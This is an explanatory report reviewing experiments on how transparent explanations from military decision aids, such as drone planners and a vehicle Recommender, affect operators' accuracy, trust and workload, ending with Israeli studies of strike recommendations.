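| 1 | The agent's goal and proposed action | Identify the lorry. Send drone B. |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Drone A is closer but has no infrared camera. |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | B should arrive in 9 minutes, but the wind could make it anything from 7 to 14. |

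Different levels can expose different mistakes. If technicians fitted drone A with an infrared camera this morning, the operator can see from the reason that the agent's records are out of date. If the lorry will reach a crowded town in 10 minutes, the reason doesn't help, but the operator can see from the prediction that B may arrive too late. With only the proposal, the operator would have to look up each drone's equipment and estimate its flight time to find these problems.

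Chen and colleagues describe a graphic that could replace some of this text. Vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

An SAT display doesn't have to show all three levels, even though each level of awareness builds on the one below in Endsley's theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. The operator would then have less to read, but in the drone example would miss the clue about the camera.

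The boundaries between the levels are not always clear. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They also put a prediction and its uncertainty together in level 3, so if people do better with a level 3 display, researchers cannot tell which of the two helped.

The 2014 report adds a fifth outcome to hits, correct rejections, misuse and disuse. An operator may reject wrong advice but then make a different mistake, for example by refusing to send drone B and sending another that doesn't have enough fuel.

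Chen and colleagues expected transparency to lower trust when it revealed an unreliable agent, rather than always raise it. They also expected workload to rise because operators would have more to read, although an agent that calculates a plan's chance of success saves them some work.

### Showing uncertainty

Chen and colleagues reviewed studies on how to display uncertainty and found conflicting results. They recommended ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities, and special training for extreme values. For example, an increase in a plan's chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1 and cuts the chance of failure from five in a hundred to one in a hundred.

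They also recommended that military displays show the chance of success instead of failure. People who see a choice in terms of losses tend to take bigger risks to avoid a certain loss. But showing success also makes the fivefold difference in failures harder to notice, which could lead to a different mistake.

In an air traffic control study they review, people did better with a graphic display of uncertainty about an aircraft's speed and heading than with a probability estimate, whether or not the display also gave the logic behind the estimate. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

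### Watching a robot that moves with soldiers

The laboratory applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot vehicle meant to accompany soldiers on foot. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested displays for the robot with 45 college students, randomly assigned to three groups of 15. The students watched an icon of the robot move along a fixed route on a map and answered questions about it. They could not direct or overrule the robot.

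Students in one group saw only coloured icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. Another group also saw zones on the map that could help or endanger the robot, such as smooth ground or an area of possible enemy shelling. The third group saw all this plus predictions of the robot's condition at the end of the route, and their zones varied in opacity to show how certain each one was. After about 45 minutes of training, all the students watched the same six scenarios in the same order.

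| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on four questions about the robot's condition | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Score on why the robot's condition had worsened | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task (11 to 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload, NASA-TLX | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
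| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

The large difference in the second row is weak evidence of a difference in understanding. Students who saw only the status icons had no information about hazards, so their correct answer was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left the question out when they compared all three groups.

A combined test of scores on the four questions that every group could answer found a significant difference between the groups, but no single question showed one after correction for multiple comparisons. The average score was slightly lower with the fullest display. Students who saw predictions and uncertainty did not differ significantly from those who saw only status and zones. Boyce and colleagues had predicted that awareness would rise with each level. They describe the results as partial support, which overstates the evidence.

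Trust rose by 3.5 points among students who saw the zones without predictions and fell slightly in the other two groups. The difference in these changes was barely significant (p = 0.045) and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation. Scores on another trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Boyce and colleagues conclude that simple displays increased trust. The experiment could not show whether the extra trust was deserved, because they did not vary the robot's reliability and the students made no decisions about relying on it.

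Another questionnaire separately measured trust in how the system gathered information, analysed it, made decisions and carried them out. In all three groups, average trust was lowest for decision-making. Chan's participants also trusted the ship-identification agent's analysis more than its decisions.

Workload did not differ significantly, either in the NASA-TLX or in ratings during the task. But with so few students, the reported averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 16-point rise in workload between the simplest and the fullest display. An experiment with 15 people per group is likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it is at least about one standard deviation. Boyce and colleagues say the study is better treated as a pilot.

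The study's most useful result was about which parts of the display the students said they had used or found useful. Of the 15 students with the fullest display, 12 named the current status icons, and none named the predictions or the uncertainty shading. These students were relying on roughly the same information the first group saw. If they ignored the predictions, their scores cannot show whether reading predictions helps, and their workload ratings cannot show how much effort it takes.

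### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which operators made actual decisions while directing a mixed team of vehicles through a series of missions. "UxV" stands for an uninhabited vehicle of any kind, in the air, on the ground or at sea. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Every operator used three displays: one with the basic plan, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also added predictions and uncertainty.

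Having only two plans made the decisions easy to score. Participants scored a hit if they chose the plan the agent ranked first and it was in fact better. They made a correct rejection if they chose the second plan when the agent had ranked the two wrongly. The fifth outcome in the 2014 report could not occur, because rejecting a wrong recommendation meant choosing the right plan. An operator in the field may have dozens of alternatives and could easily spot a bad plan without finding a good one.

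Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment made better use of the agent's advice when the agent was more transparent, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Their workload and response time did not increase. These results were better than those in Chan's experiment, where more transparency increased hits but did not improve correct rejections.

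One possible reason is the kind of mistake the agent made. Chan's agent erred because it lacked information, which its stated reasons could not reveal. When a planning agent ranks two plans wrongly, the operator can compare its reasons and predictions for both. For example, if the agent favours a plan for its speed but the commander has asked for stealth, the operator can see that the agent prioritised the wrong factor.

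A follow-up separated uncertainty from prediction, which the 2016 experiment had shown together. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface built on the SAT model, reports that usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, but performance rose and operators relied more on key parts of the interface. People can therefore do better with information they find awkward to use, so studies such as Rummel's, which chose between designs by asking officers for their opinions, may not identify the design that works best.

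*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a summary of the laboratory's work, also reports that showing uncertainty did not raise trust any further. It could still improve decisions. In the drone example, the range of 7 to 14 minutes gives the operator no reason to trust the agent more, but it is a good reason to reject the plan if the lorry is 10 minutes from town.

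*Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2017) covers the robot and the planning agent, and claims that performance and trust calibration improved as transparency increased. The 2015 robot experiment cannot support that claim because it didn't measure decisions or calibration. The planning experiments are much better evidence, at least for performance, because participants could accept or reject the agent's advice and the researchers knew when that advice was wrong.

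### Army aviators with and without an explanation panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict these results. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, they report that transparency increased pilots' workload, and they recommend hiding the machine's reasoning by default when demands are high. They work at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, and two of them had also worked on Ranes and colleagues' experiment with 17 aviators.

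The participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They performed four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software could take over any of the tasks and performed each slightly better than a novice. It estimated the aviator's workload from the current combination of tasks. The software acted to take over a task when the estimate rose above an upper threshold and to give one back when the estimate fell below a lower threshold.

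The transparent display showed pilots a panel with the estimated workload over the past 10 seconds, a forecast for the next 5 and the thresholds. The opaque display showed only a switch for each task. The researchers also varied who controlled the switches. In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the software made the change. Each pilot worked for 10 minutes in each of the four combinations, in varying order.

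Only the voluntary condition involved a decision aid as this report defines it, because in the forced condition the pilot had nothing to decide. Vogl and colleagues did not classify the suggestions as right or wrong, so there are no rates of hits or misuse. The transparent display gave pilots more control as well as more information, because the panel let them partly adjust how the software made its decisions.

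The table averages the voluntary and forced conditions. The printed report reverses the signs of the task scores so that higher values mean more workload. This table restores the original signs, so higher scores are better.

| | Opaque | Transparent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
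| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection questions (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | No |

The pilots did not rate their workload as higher with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues base their conclusion on a test that combined ten measures, including task scores, ratings, pupil size and heart rhythm. Transparency had a significant effect on the combined score (p = 0.002) and accounted for about a third of its relevant variation (η² = 0.35), but this result does not show which display was better.

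Only two of the ten measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between the displays when tested separately. Vogl and colleagues say that transparency made both worse, probably because they mixed up signs, but both averages are better with the transparent display. In a follow-up analysis, a reversed multitasking score contributed positively to a combined score that was higher with the opaque display. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as more efficient multitasking, but a higher reversed score means less efficient multitasking.

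Their claim that pilots were better at projection with the opaque display has the same problem, because the average projection score was more than twice as high with the transparent display. One of the projection questions asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, so a high score does not necessarily mean a pilot could foresee events in a real cockpit.

Comprehension is the only measure in the table on which the opaque display was significantly better. Most of this difference came from the forced condition, where scores fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with the panel, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.82 in the voluntary condition. A pilot who is reading the panel may miss a change that the software makes unprompted, but will probably know about one that needs their approval.

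Unless the table of averages is mislabelled, the experiment does not support hiding the software's reasoning to reduce workload. But it gives some support for letting pilots decide when to hand over a task, because comprehension was much better in the voluntary condition with either display.

The evidence that voluntary control improved trust is weaker. It comes mainly from how long pilots looked at tasks the software was performing, particularly fuel management. Vogl and colleagues treat less looking as a sign of more trust. But pilots in the voluntary condition could hand over a task when it seemed to need little attention, which might be why they looked at it less. Looking less is also not always appropriate when the software performs little better than a novice.

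### Why workload and trust results differ

In the wider literature, transparency tends to help. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found promising effects on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the explanation into the main display. An earlier review, *Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, 2020), and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) also found performance benefits.

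An average over such studies is hard to apply to a particular display because they tested different kinds of "more transparency". Boyce and colleagues showed hazard zones, Chan gave written reasons, and Vogl and colleagues showed a workload forecast. The comparison displays also differed. Chan's simplest display already gave some explanation, so it left less room for improvement than a display with only a recommendation would have.

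Workload can go either way because an explanation takes effort to read but may save the operator from looking something up. Suppose reading a reason takes r seconds and checking the same point without it takes s seconds. If the operator would otherwise have checked in a proportion q of cases, the average change in time per decision is

r − q × s

With r = 3 and s = 15, the explanation saves time for an operator who would otherwise have checked more than one case in five, and slows down one who would have checked fewer. A careful operator may therefore welcome a display that a trusting operator finds burdensome. The trusting operator may still benefit more from it, if reading the reason reveals errors they would otherwise have missed.

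The effect of the extra information in fuller displays depends on the pace of the task. When people can take as long as they like, they may work longer at the same level of effort, which may be why Chan's participants were slower to reject wrong advice with the fuller displays but did not report more workload. Someone flying an aircraft cannot slow down in this way, so the extra information may instead increase their workload or worsen their performance on another task.

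Trust can differ between studies even if an explanation works equally well in all of them. Suppose operators rate their trust in every recommendation at 4 out of 7 without an explanation, but with one they rate correct recommendations 5 and wrong ones 1. The explanation would then raise average trust only if more than three quarters of the recommendations were correct.

| Correct recommendations | Average trust without explanations | Average trust with explanations |
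|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 of 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 of 8 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

A researcher who asked for one overall trust rating at the end would find that transparency lowered trust, left it unchanged or raised it, depending only on the agent's reliability, even though operators in all three cases had become much better at telling which recommendations to trust. Researchers could detect this improvement by asking for a rating after each recommendation, or by varying reliability as well as transparency, as Gegoff and colleagues did in Australia.

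## Australian experiments on transparent advice under time limits

Gegoff and colleagues belong to a group of psychologists at the University of Western Australia who have used one laboratory task, with small changes, in a series of experiments. The Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), Australia's defence research organisation, paid A$24,190 towards the university's *Investigating automation transparency effects on UXV command and control* project, which ran from April 2018 to June 2020. DST Group specialists also advised on the displays. DST Group planned further studies with the university to find out what information operators need about a machine's reasoning, how much of it they need, and how to present it. It intended to produce guidelines for designing such displays and for testing them in realistic simulations with members of the Australian Defence Force.

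Most participants so far have been students. The task hardly changes between experiments, so the results are easier to compare than those of the US Army experiments, which differed in their agents, displays and decisions.

### One mission

On each mission, the participant sends one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area on a map. The vehicles differ in three capabilities: travel time to the area, discoverability (how easily others can detect them) and fuel consumption. Lower numbers are better on all three. Each capability has a weighting for the mission, and the better vehicle is, in effect, the one that has lower numbers on the capabilities whose weightings add up to more.

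The map also shows four hazards, such as thunderstorms. A hazard changes one of a vehicle's numbers by a stated amount, but only if it is on that vehicle's path. Software called the Recommender uses the same figures to offer one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant chooses a plan and then gets feedback on whether the advice and the choice were right.

In this invented mission, a thunderstorm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes to its journey:

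| Capability | Weighting | Ground vehicle | Aircraft, ignoring the storm | Aircraft, allowing for the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 30 | 24 | 38 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 26 | 20 | 20 |

The ground vehicle is the right choice because it is better on time and discoverability, which together count for 90 per cent. If the Recommender does not account for the storm, the aircraft seems better on time and fuel, which count for 55 per cent, and the Recommender wrongly proposes the aircraft.

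With low transparency, the participant sees the recommendation and a table in which more important capabilities have taller rows. To catch the mistake, the participant has to notice the storm on the aircraft's path, add 14 to 24 and compare the result with 30.

Medium transparency adds bar graphs of the Recommender's final scores. The bar for the aircraft's time shows 24 when it should show 38, but someone would notice the error only by working out the correct figure or seeing that 24 is still the original figure on the map.

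High transparency also shows how the Recommender calculated each score. Each bar has a symbol above it for every hazard the Recommender included, with the amount that hazard added to or subtracted from the score. In the example, the storm symbol is on the aircraft's path but missing from the graph, so the participant can find the error by matching symbols, without any arithmetic.

The Recommender can also account for a hazard but add the wrong amount of time for it. If it added 10 minutes for the storm instead of 14, the aircraft's time would be 34 minutes, still longer than the ground vehicle's 30. The Recommender would then correctly propose the ground vehicle despite the error. The researchers include some such missions so that participants cannot simply reject the advice whenever they spot a fault.

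The high-transparency display, unlike the reasons Chan's ship-identification agent gave, shows exactly where the calculation went wrong. If explanations can help people catch bad advice, they should help in this task.

### Twelve seconds instead of 25

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. High transparency led them to use the advice more accurately and to rate the aid as more trustworthy and usable, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter time limit.

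The explanation could still have helped people under pressure. Suppose that transparency raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent when people have 25 seconds, and from 72 to 77 per cent when they have 12. The shorter time lowers accuracy by eight points with either display, so transparency has not reduced the effect of time pressure, but it still adds five points when people have only 12 seconds. The finding fits this pattern, in which the two effects add up.

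*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* helps show how tight a 12-second limit is. Students in that experiment used displays adapted from Tatasciore and Loft's and had up to 25 seconds to decide. Their correct decisions took 11.7 seconds on average with low transparency and 10.7 with high transparency. In practice missions without the aid, they took about 14 seconds. A 25-second limit therefore puts little pressure on a typical participant, while a 12-second limit would cut short a large share of decisions. Gegoff and colleagues' 60-second limit was far longer than most participants needed, so their results provide little evidence about time pressure.

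High transparency saved the students about a second per decision. It did not help most under the 12-second limit, even though a second is a larger share of the time available there. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the extra information. Someone in a hurry might glance at the bars but skip matching the hazard symbols, which is the step that exposes an omission.

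Their experiment could not show whether transparency speeds up decisions under pressure, because they fixed the decision time. For an operator who can stop early, a display that saves a second on each decision might leave more time for the next one.

Doing another task at the same time causes a similar problem. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports that transparency also failed to offset the negative effects of a second task that participants had to do without automation. This setup is closer to that of Vogl and colleagues' experiment, in which Army aviators managed four tasks at once.

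In a visual-search task, participants looked for target letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable decision aid. Time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was present when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. They searched less of the image when they were short of time or had the aid, and they followed the aid without thoroughly checking its advice.

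A simple model can reconcile this with Tatasciore and Loft's result. Suppose an operator checks a share k of the recommendations and accepts the rest unchecked. If the operator is right in a proportion p of the checked cases, and the aid's reliability is r, then

accuracy = k × p + (1 − k) × r

Suppose that p, the operator's accuracy on checked cases, is 90 per cent, and that time pressure reduces the share of cases checked from 80 to 40 per cent. With an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time, overall accuracy falls from 87 to 81 per cent. With one that is right 95 per cent of the time, it rises from 91 to 93 per cent. Time pressure therefore does the most harm when the aid is least reliable. Steady average accuracy with a very reliable aid can also be misleading, because an operator who checks less will miss more of the aid's rare mistakes.

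### More good advice accepted, as much bad advice missed

Gegoff and colleagues' reliability study shows that people can miss bad advice even when they have plenty of time. Its four groups, of 48 or 49 people each, completed 120 missions with either medium or high transparency and a Recommender that was reliable on 65 or 90 per cent of missions. The researchers counted a mission as unreliable whenever the Recommender's figures were faulty, even if it proposed the right vehicle. They told participants that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", but did not give the percentage.

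| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, under the study's strict definition | 88% | 94% |
| Time for correct decisions | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload, NASA-TLX | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Correct rejections with the 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |

The first three rows combine the results for both levels of reliability, and all three differences were significant. The gain in hits occurred largely with the less reliable aid. With medium transparency, participants scored about one standard deviation fewer hits when the aid was less reliable. With high transparency, reliability made no significant difference to hits. Participants who can check the calculation on each mission have less need to judge the advice by the aid's past record, so they are less likely to reject good advice from an aid that is often wrong.

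Correct rejections did not improve. With the more reliable aid, participants accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations regardless of display. On average, they used less than a third of the 60 seconds they had, so lack of time cannot explain these errors.

A likely reason is that high transparency makes good advice easy to confirm. When the advice is good, each hazard on a path has its symbol above the correct bar, the numbers agree, and the participant can accept the plan quickly. Bad advice often shows up only as a missing symbol, which a person has to look for. People who expect the aid to be right may not look, and they see nothing else in the graph to make them doubt the advice.

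The strict definition of a hit complicates this account, because some of the increase in hits may have come from better detection of harmless errors in the Recommender's figures. The overall hit rate combines missions with such errors and missions where all the figures were correct.

With high transparency, participants rejected 76 per cent of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but 65 per cent of those from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency did not prevent the misuse that comes with a reliable aid. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.02 is for a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.04. The effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12). Each participant's rate also depended on only a few decisions, because the more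 reliable aid gave wrong advice on at most 12 missions.

Checking a reliable aid less closely is also partly reasonable. If one aid gave wrong advice in 10 of 100 missions and the other in 35, an operator would, at these rates, accept about 3.5 wrong recommendations from the first and 8.4 from the second. The operator would still make fewer such mistakes with the more reliable aid, though each of its errors would be more likely to be accepted.

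Participants gave the more reliable aid an average trust rating of 3.14 out of 5 and the less reliable one 2.30. Transparency made no difference to trust, although it increased hits and saved 4.5 seconds per correct decision.

The 2024 experiment, in which a hit simply meant accepting correct advice, gives a clearer view of the benefit. At 75 per cent reliability, 100 missions include 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. The following counts are averages over students with and without confidence information:

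| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 64.5 of 75 | 68.3 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 18.0 of 25 | 18.3 of 25 |
| Right decisions | 82.5 | 86.5 |

Nearly all of the gain of four decisions came from accepting more good advice. Before using the aid, the students were right on about 83 per cent of their practice missions. Compared with that baseline, the aid improved their accuracy only when its display was highly transparent. The aid's true benefit may be even smaller, because the students had less experience during the practice missions.

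### When checking is worth the time

Operators could use an aid's stated confidence in each recommendation to decide where to spend their time. In the 2024 experiment, advice was labelled "highly confident" on half the missions and "somewhat confident" on the other half. Both labels were accurate, with "highly confident" advice right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" advice right 60 per cent of the time.

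Students accepted advice more readily when it was labelled highly confident than when it was labelled somewhat confident. They accepted 91 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 87 per cent, but rejected only 64 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 74 per cent. They also decided faster, in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0, and reported slightly less workload. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no confidence labels, and the labels did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

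The aid's stated confidence changed hits and correct rejections by about as much with high transparency as with low. The researchers had hoped instead that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to check the graph, so that transparency would help most on the missions where the aid was likely to be wrong.

Comparing the students with someone who accepts every recommendation shows where their checking paid off:

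| Aid's stated confidence | Right decisions if all advice is accepted | Students' right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" (50 missions) | 30 | About 41 |
| "Highly confident" (50 missions) | 45 | About 44 |

Checking low-confidence advice gained the students 11 right decisions. Checking high-confidence advice lost them one, because they rejected about four correct recommendations while catching about three wrong ones. Checking can still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice, as it would if the recommendation were to fire on someone. For a choice between two search vehicles, an operator with a long queue of missions would do better to accept highly confident advice at once and use the time saved to check the rest.

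This rule works only if the labels are accurate, and the students could learn that they were because they received feedback after every mission.

Raising the stakes is another way to encourage checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft and colleagues paid participants according to their decisions, with more money at risk on some decisions than on others. Participants could pay each time to check the advice with a calculator. When more was at risk, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported higher workload.

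Greater transparency did not make these participants more accurate, but those who had it used the calculator less, and higher stakes no longer slowed them down. This may be because the display gave them, for free, information they would otherwise have got from the calculator. If so, it saved time and money without reducing accuracy. The display may also have led some participants to feel they had checked the advice when they had only read it. The unchanged accuracy rate does not rule this out, because losses on some decisions could have cancelled gains on others.

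In another of the group's experiments, whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, software prompted them to take their time and check the display carefully. Such a prompt addresses misuse more directly than a better graph does, but an operator with only 12 seconds can hardly follow it.

### Information without a recommendation

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the benefit of extra information from the benefit of explaining advice, which the British cockpit experiments could not do. They divided 142 students into groups that received no, medium or high added information. The two information displays used the same kinds of graph as the medium- and high-transparency displays. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and had up to 60 seconds for each mission. The Recommender proposed the right vehicle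 on 82.5 per cent of missions.

Students chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with a recommendation and 85 per cent without. Even without recommendations, they were slightly more accurate than the aid alone. An aid that is less accurate than the person using it can still help if the two make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is wrong.

Among students given recommendations, those who also had the extra information were right on 91 per cent of missions, significantly more than those without it. Among students given no recommendations, the information made no significant difference. This suggests that the information helped students judge the advice. However, a more direct test found no significant difference between the information's effects with and without recommendations (p = 0.28), so the experiment does not rule out a similar small benefit in both cases.

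The researchers also expected students to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation. After each mission, students in the two information groups said whether the information had been accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without recommendations and 93 per cent with them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but was less than one mission in 60.

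The most useful result for hurried operators concerns speed. These figures average the missions with and without recommendations:

| | No added information | Medium information | High information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for correct decisions | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload, NASA-TLX | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Like participants in the reliability study, students were faster with high than with medium information, but they were fastest with no added information. The 4.5 seconds that high transparency saved in the reliability study were therefore relative to medium transparency, and do not show that an explanation is faster than a bare recommendation. The medium display may have been slow because it gave students scores without the working they needed to check them, whereas the high display showed more and left them less to work out.

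The comparison with no added information is somewhat biased against the graphs. Only the students with graphs had to judge whether the information was accurate, and many probably checked it before choosing a vehicle. In the 2024 experiment, nobody had this extra task, and participants were about a second faster with high transparency than with low transparency.

The two experiments with medium and high displays also produced different results for trust. Transparency had no effect on trust in the reliability study, but in the 2025 experiment students rated their trust at 2.57 out of 5 with high information and 2.14 with medium. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, even though these students usually followed the aid when it was right. People can evidently make good use of advice from a system they say they do not much trust, particularly when they can check it.

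### Letting operators choose how much to see

Operators could also choose for each mission whether to view an explanation, which Tatasciore and colleagues call adaptable transparency. They reasoned that people who ask for information will read it more carefully than people who are shown it automatically, and so might catch more of the bad advice. In two experiments, they compared adaptable transparency with fixed low and fixed high transparency, using a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time.

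In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, rated the mission's difficulty and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. When they had a choice, they asked for high transparency on 39 per cent of missions. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. They chose high transparency only slightly more often when a wrong decision would cost them more money, on 40 per cent of missions compared with 37 per cent.

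In the second experiment, 88 students had up to 30 seconds per mission and could switch on the extra information at any point. They did so on 43 per cent of missions, but 21 never used it and 12 used it every time. Students could call up the information without penalty or delay, so many apparently felt that reading it was not worth the effort.

In both experiments, students were no better at telling correct from wrong advice when given the choice than with either fixed display. In the first, they also reported a higher workload when they had to choose. It is hard to say whether they should have asked for the information more often. Comparing their accuracy with and without it would be misleading, because they mostly asked for it on harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

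Fixed high transparency had little advantage over fixed low transparency. In the first experiment, it raised hits from 88 to 92 per cent but also made students more inclined to agree with the aid (bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48), and it did not improve sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that mixing low- and high-transparency missions in random order kept students from settling on a way to use the graph, or that the six-second preview had already given them part of its benefit.

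The second experiment had no preview and kept each display in its own block of 50 missions. Its results suggest that practice matters. In the first block, students with high transparency did no better than those with low transparency. In the last block, those with high transparency accepted more correct advice, were better at telling it from wrong advice and decided faster. The differences were about 0.6 standard deviations. These comparisons are between different people, about 30 in each group, so they need repeating. If the results hold up, a short experiment will underestimate how much such a display can help a trained operator.

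Some people may also be better able to use an explanation than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links the benefit to a person's ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions, and suggests considering this ability when selecting and training operators. Work in a combat information centre or a cockpit relies heavily on the same ability, so an explanation that takes concentration to use may fail when operators most need it.

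### The pooled analysis

Because their new results did not match the earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined the difference between fixed high and fixed low transparency across six of the group's experiments, including these two. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect may vary from one experiment to the next. In its usual form, the combined difference is

D = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

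Here dᵢ is the difference in experiment i, vᵢ is the uncertainty of that difference, and τ² is the variation in the true effect between experiments. More precise experiments get more weight, but the weights become more equal when the true effect varies a lot.

On average, high transparency increased hits and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised ratings of trust and usability. It also increased the bias towards agreeing with the aid, and it did not improve correct rejections of wrong recommendations. A single experiment might have missed an improvement in correct rejections because it included few wrong recommendations, but this explanation is less convincing when six experiments combined show none.

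The analysis shows a fairly consistent pattern for this task and laboratory, but it does not show that explanation aids work in general. Only one of the included experiments manipulated time pressure, and the researchers had to exclude it from the decision-time result.

It also leaves out some less favourable evidence. In 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues published an experiment on managing several uninhabited vehicles. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants given more transparency agreed with the aid more, rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling correct advice from wrong. This experiment cannot be among the four earlier experiments in the pooled analysis, because sensitivity rose in all four. Loft and colleagues' experiment on decision risk, in which transparency did not improve accuracy, is probably missing too. Differences in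 the task or displays may justify leaving these experiments out, but including them would probably have reduced the average benefit.

The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* cites an experiment with an agent called "the Recommender" as evidence that transparency improves accuracy. This is very probably the same experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. Both descriptions could be right if the experiment had more than two levels of transparency and accuracy rose at one step and fell at another. In a separate review for DST Group, Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results, and called for research into which information helps an operator in a given situation.

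## Israeli experiments on explaining recommended strikes

In the Australian experiments, students learned after every mission whether they had chosen the right vehicle. An officer deciding on a strike has no such record of the right answer, and part of the decision is a legal and moral judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that under the law of war humans must determine whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Two officers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive.

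*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes using a replica of a military targeting aid. That is roughly ten times as many participants as in the largest experiment described so far. The researchers tested whether people would show automation bias, following the machine even against other evidence, or algorithm aversion, discounting advice because it came from a machine.

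### The replica and the scenarios

Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) had announced the project a year earlier in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. They planned an experimental survey in which military personnel would assess intelligence about a target in simulated scenarios. The intelligence would come from either AI or human analysts.

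The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted the article's abstract in *AI for Military Support*. In it, the researchers say they reconstructed a real system's interface and functions, but they do not name the system or describe the screen. Press reports claimed that operators of one Israeli system, Lavender, approved some of its targets in as little as 20 seconds. However, Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed sources behind its account, and the Israeli military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

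Some scenarios involved high collateral damage, meaning the strike would probably cause a lot of harm to civilians. The abstract does not say how many casualties were expected at each level of collateral damage.

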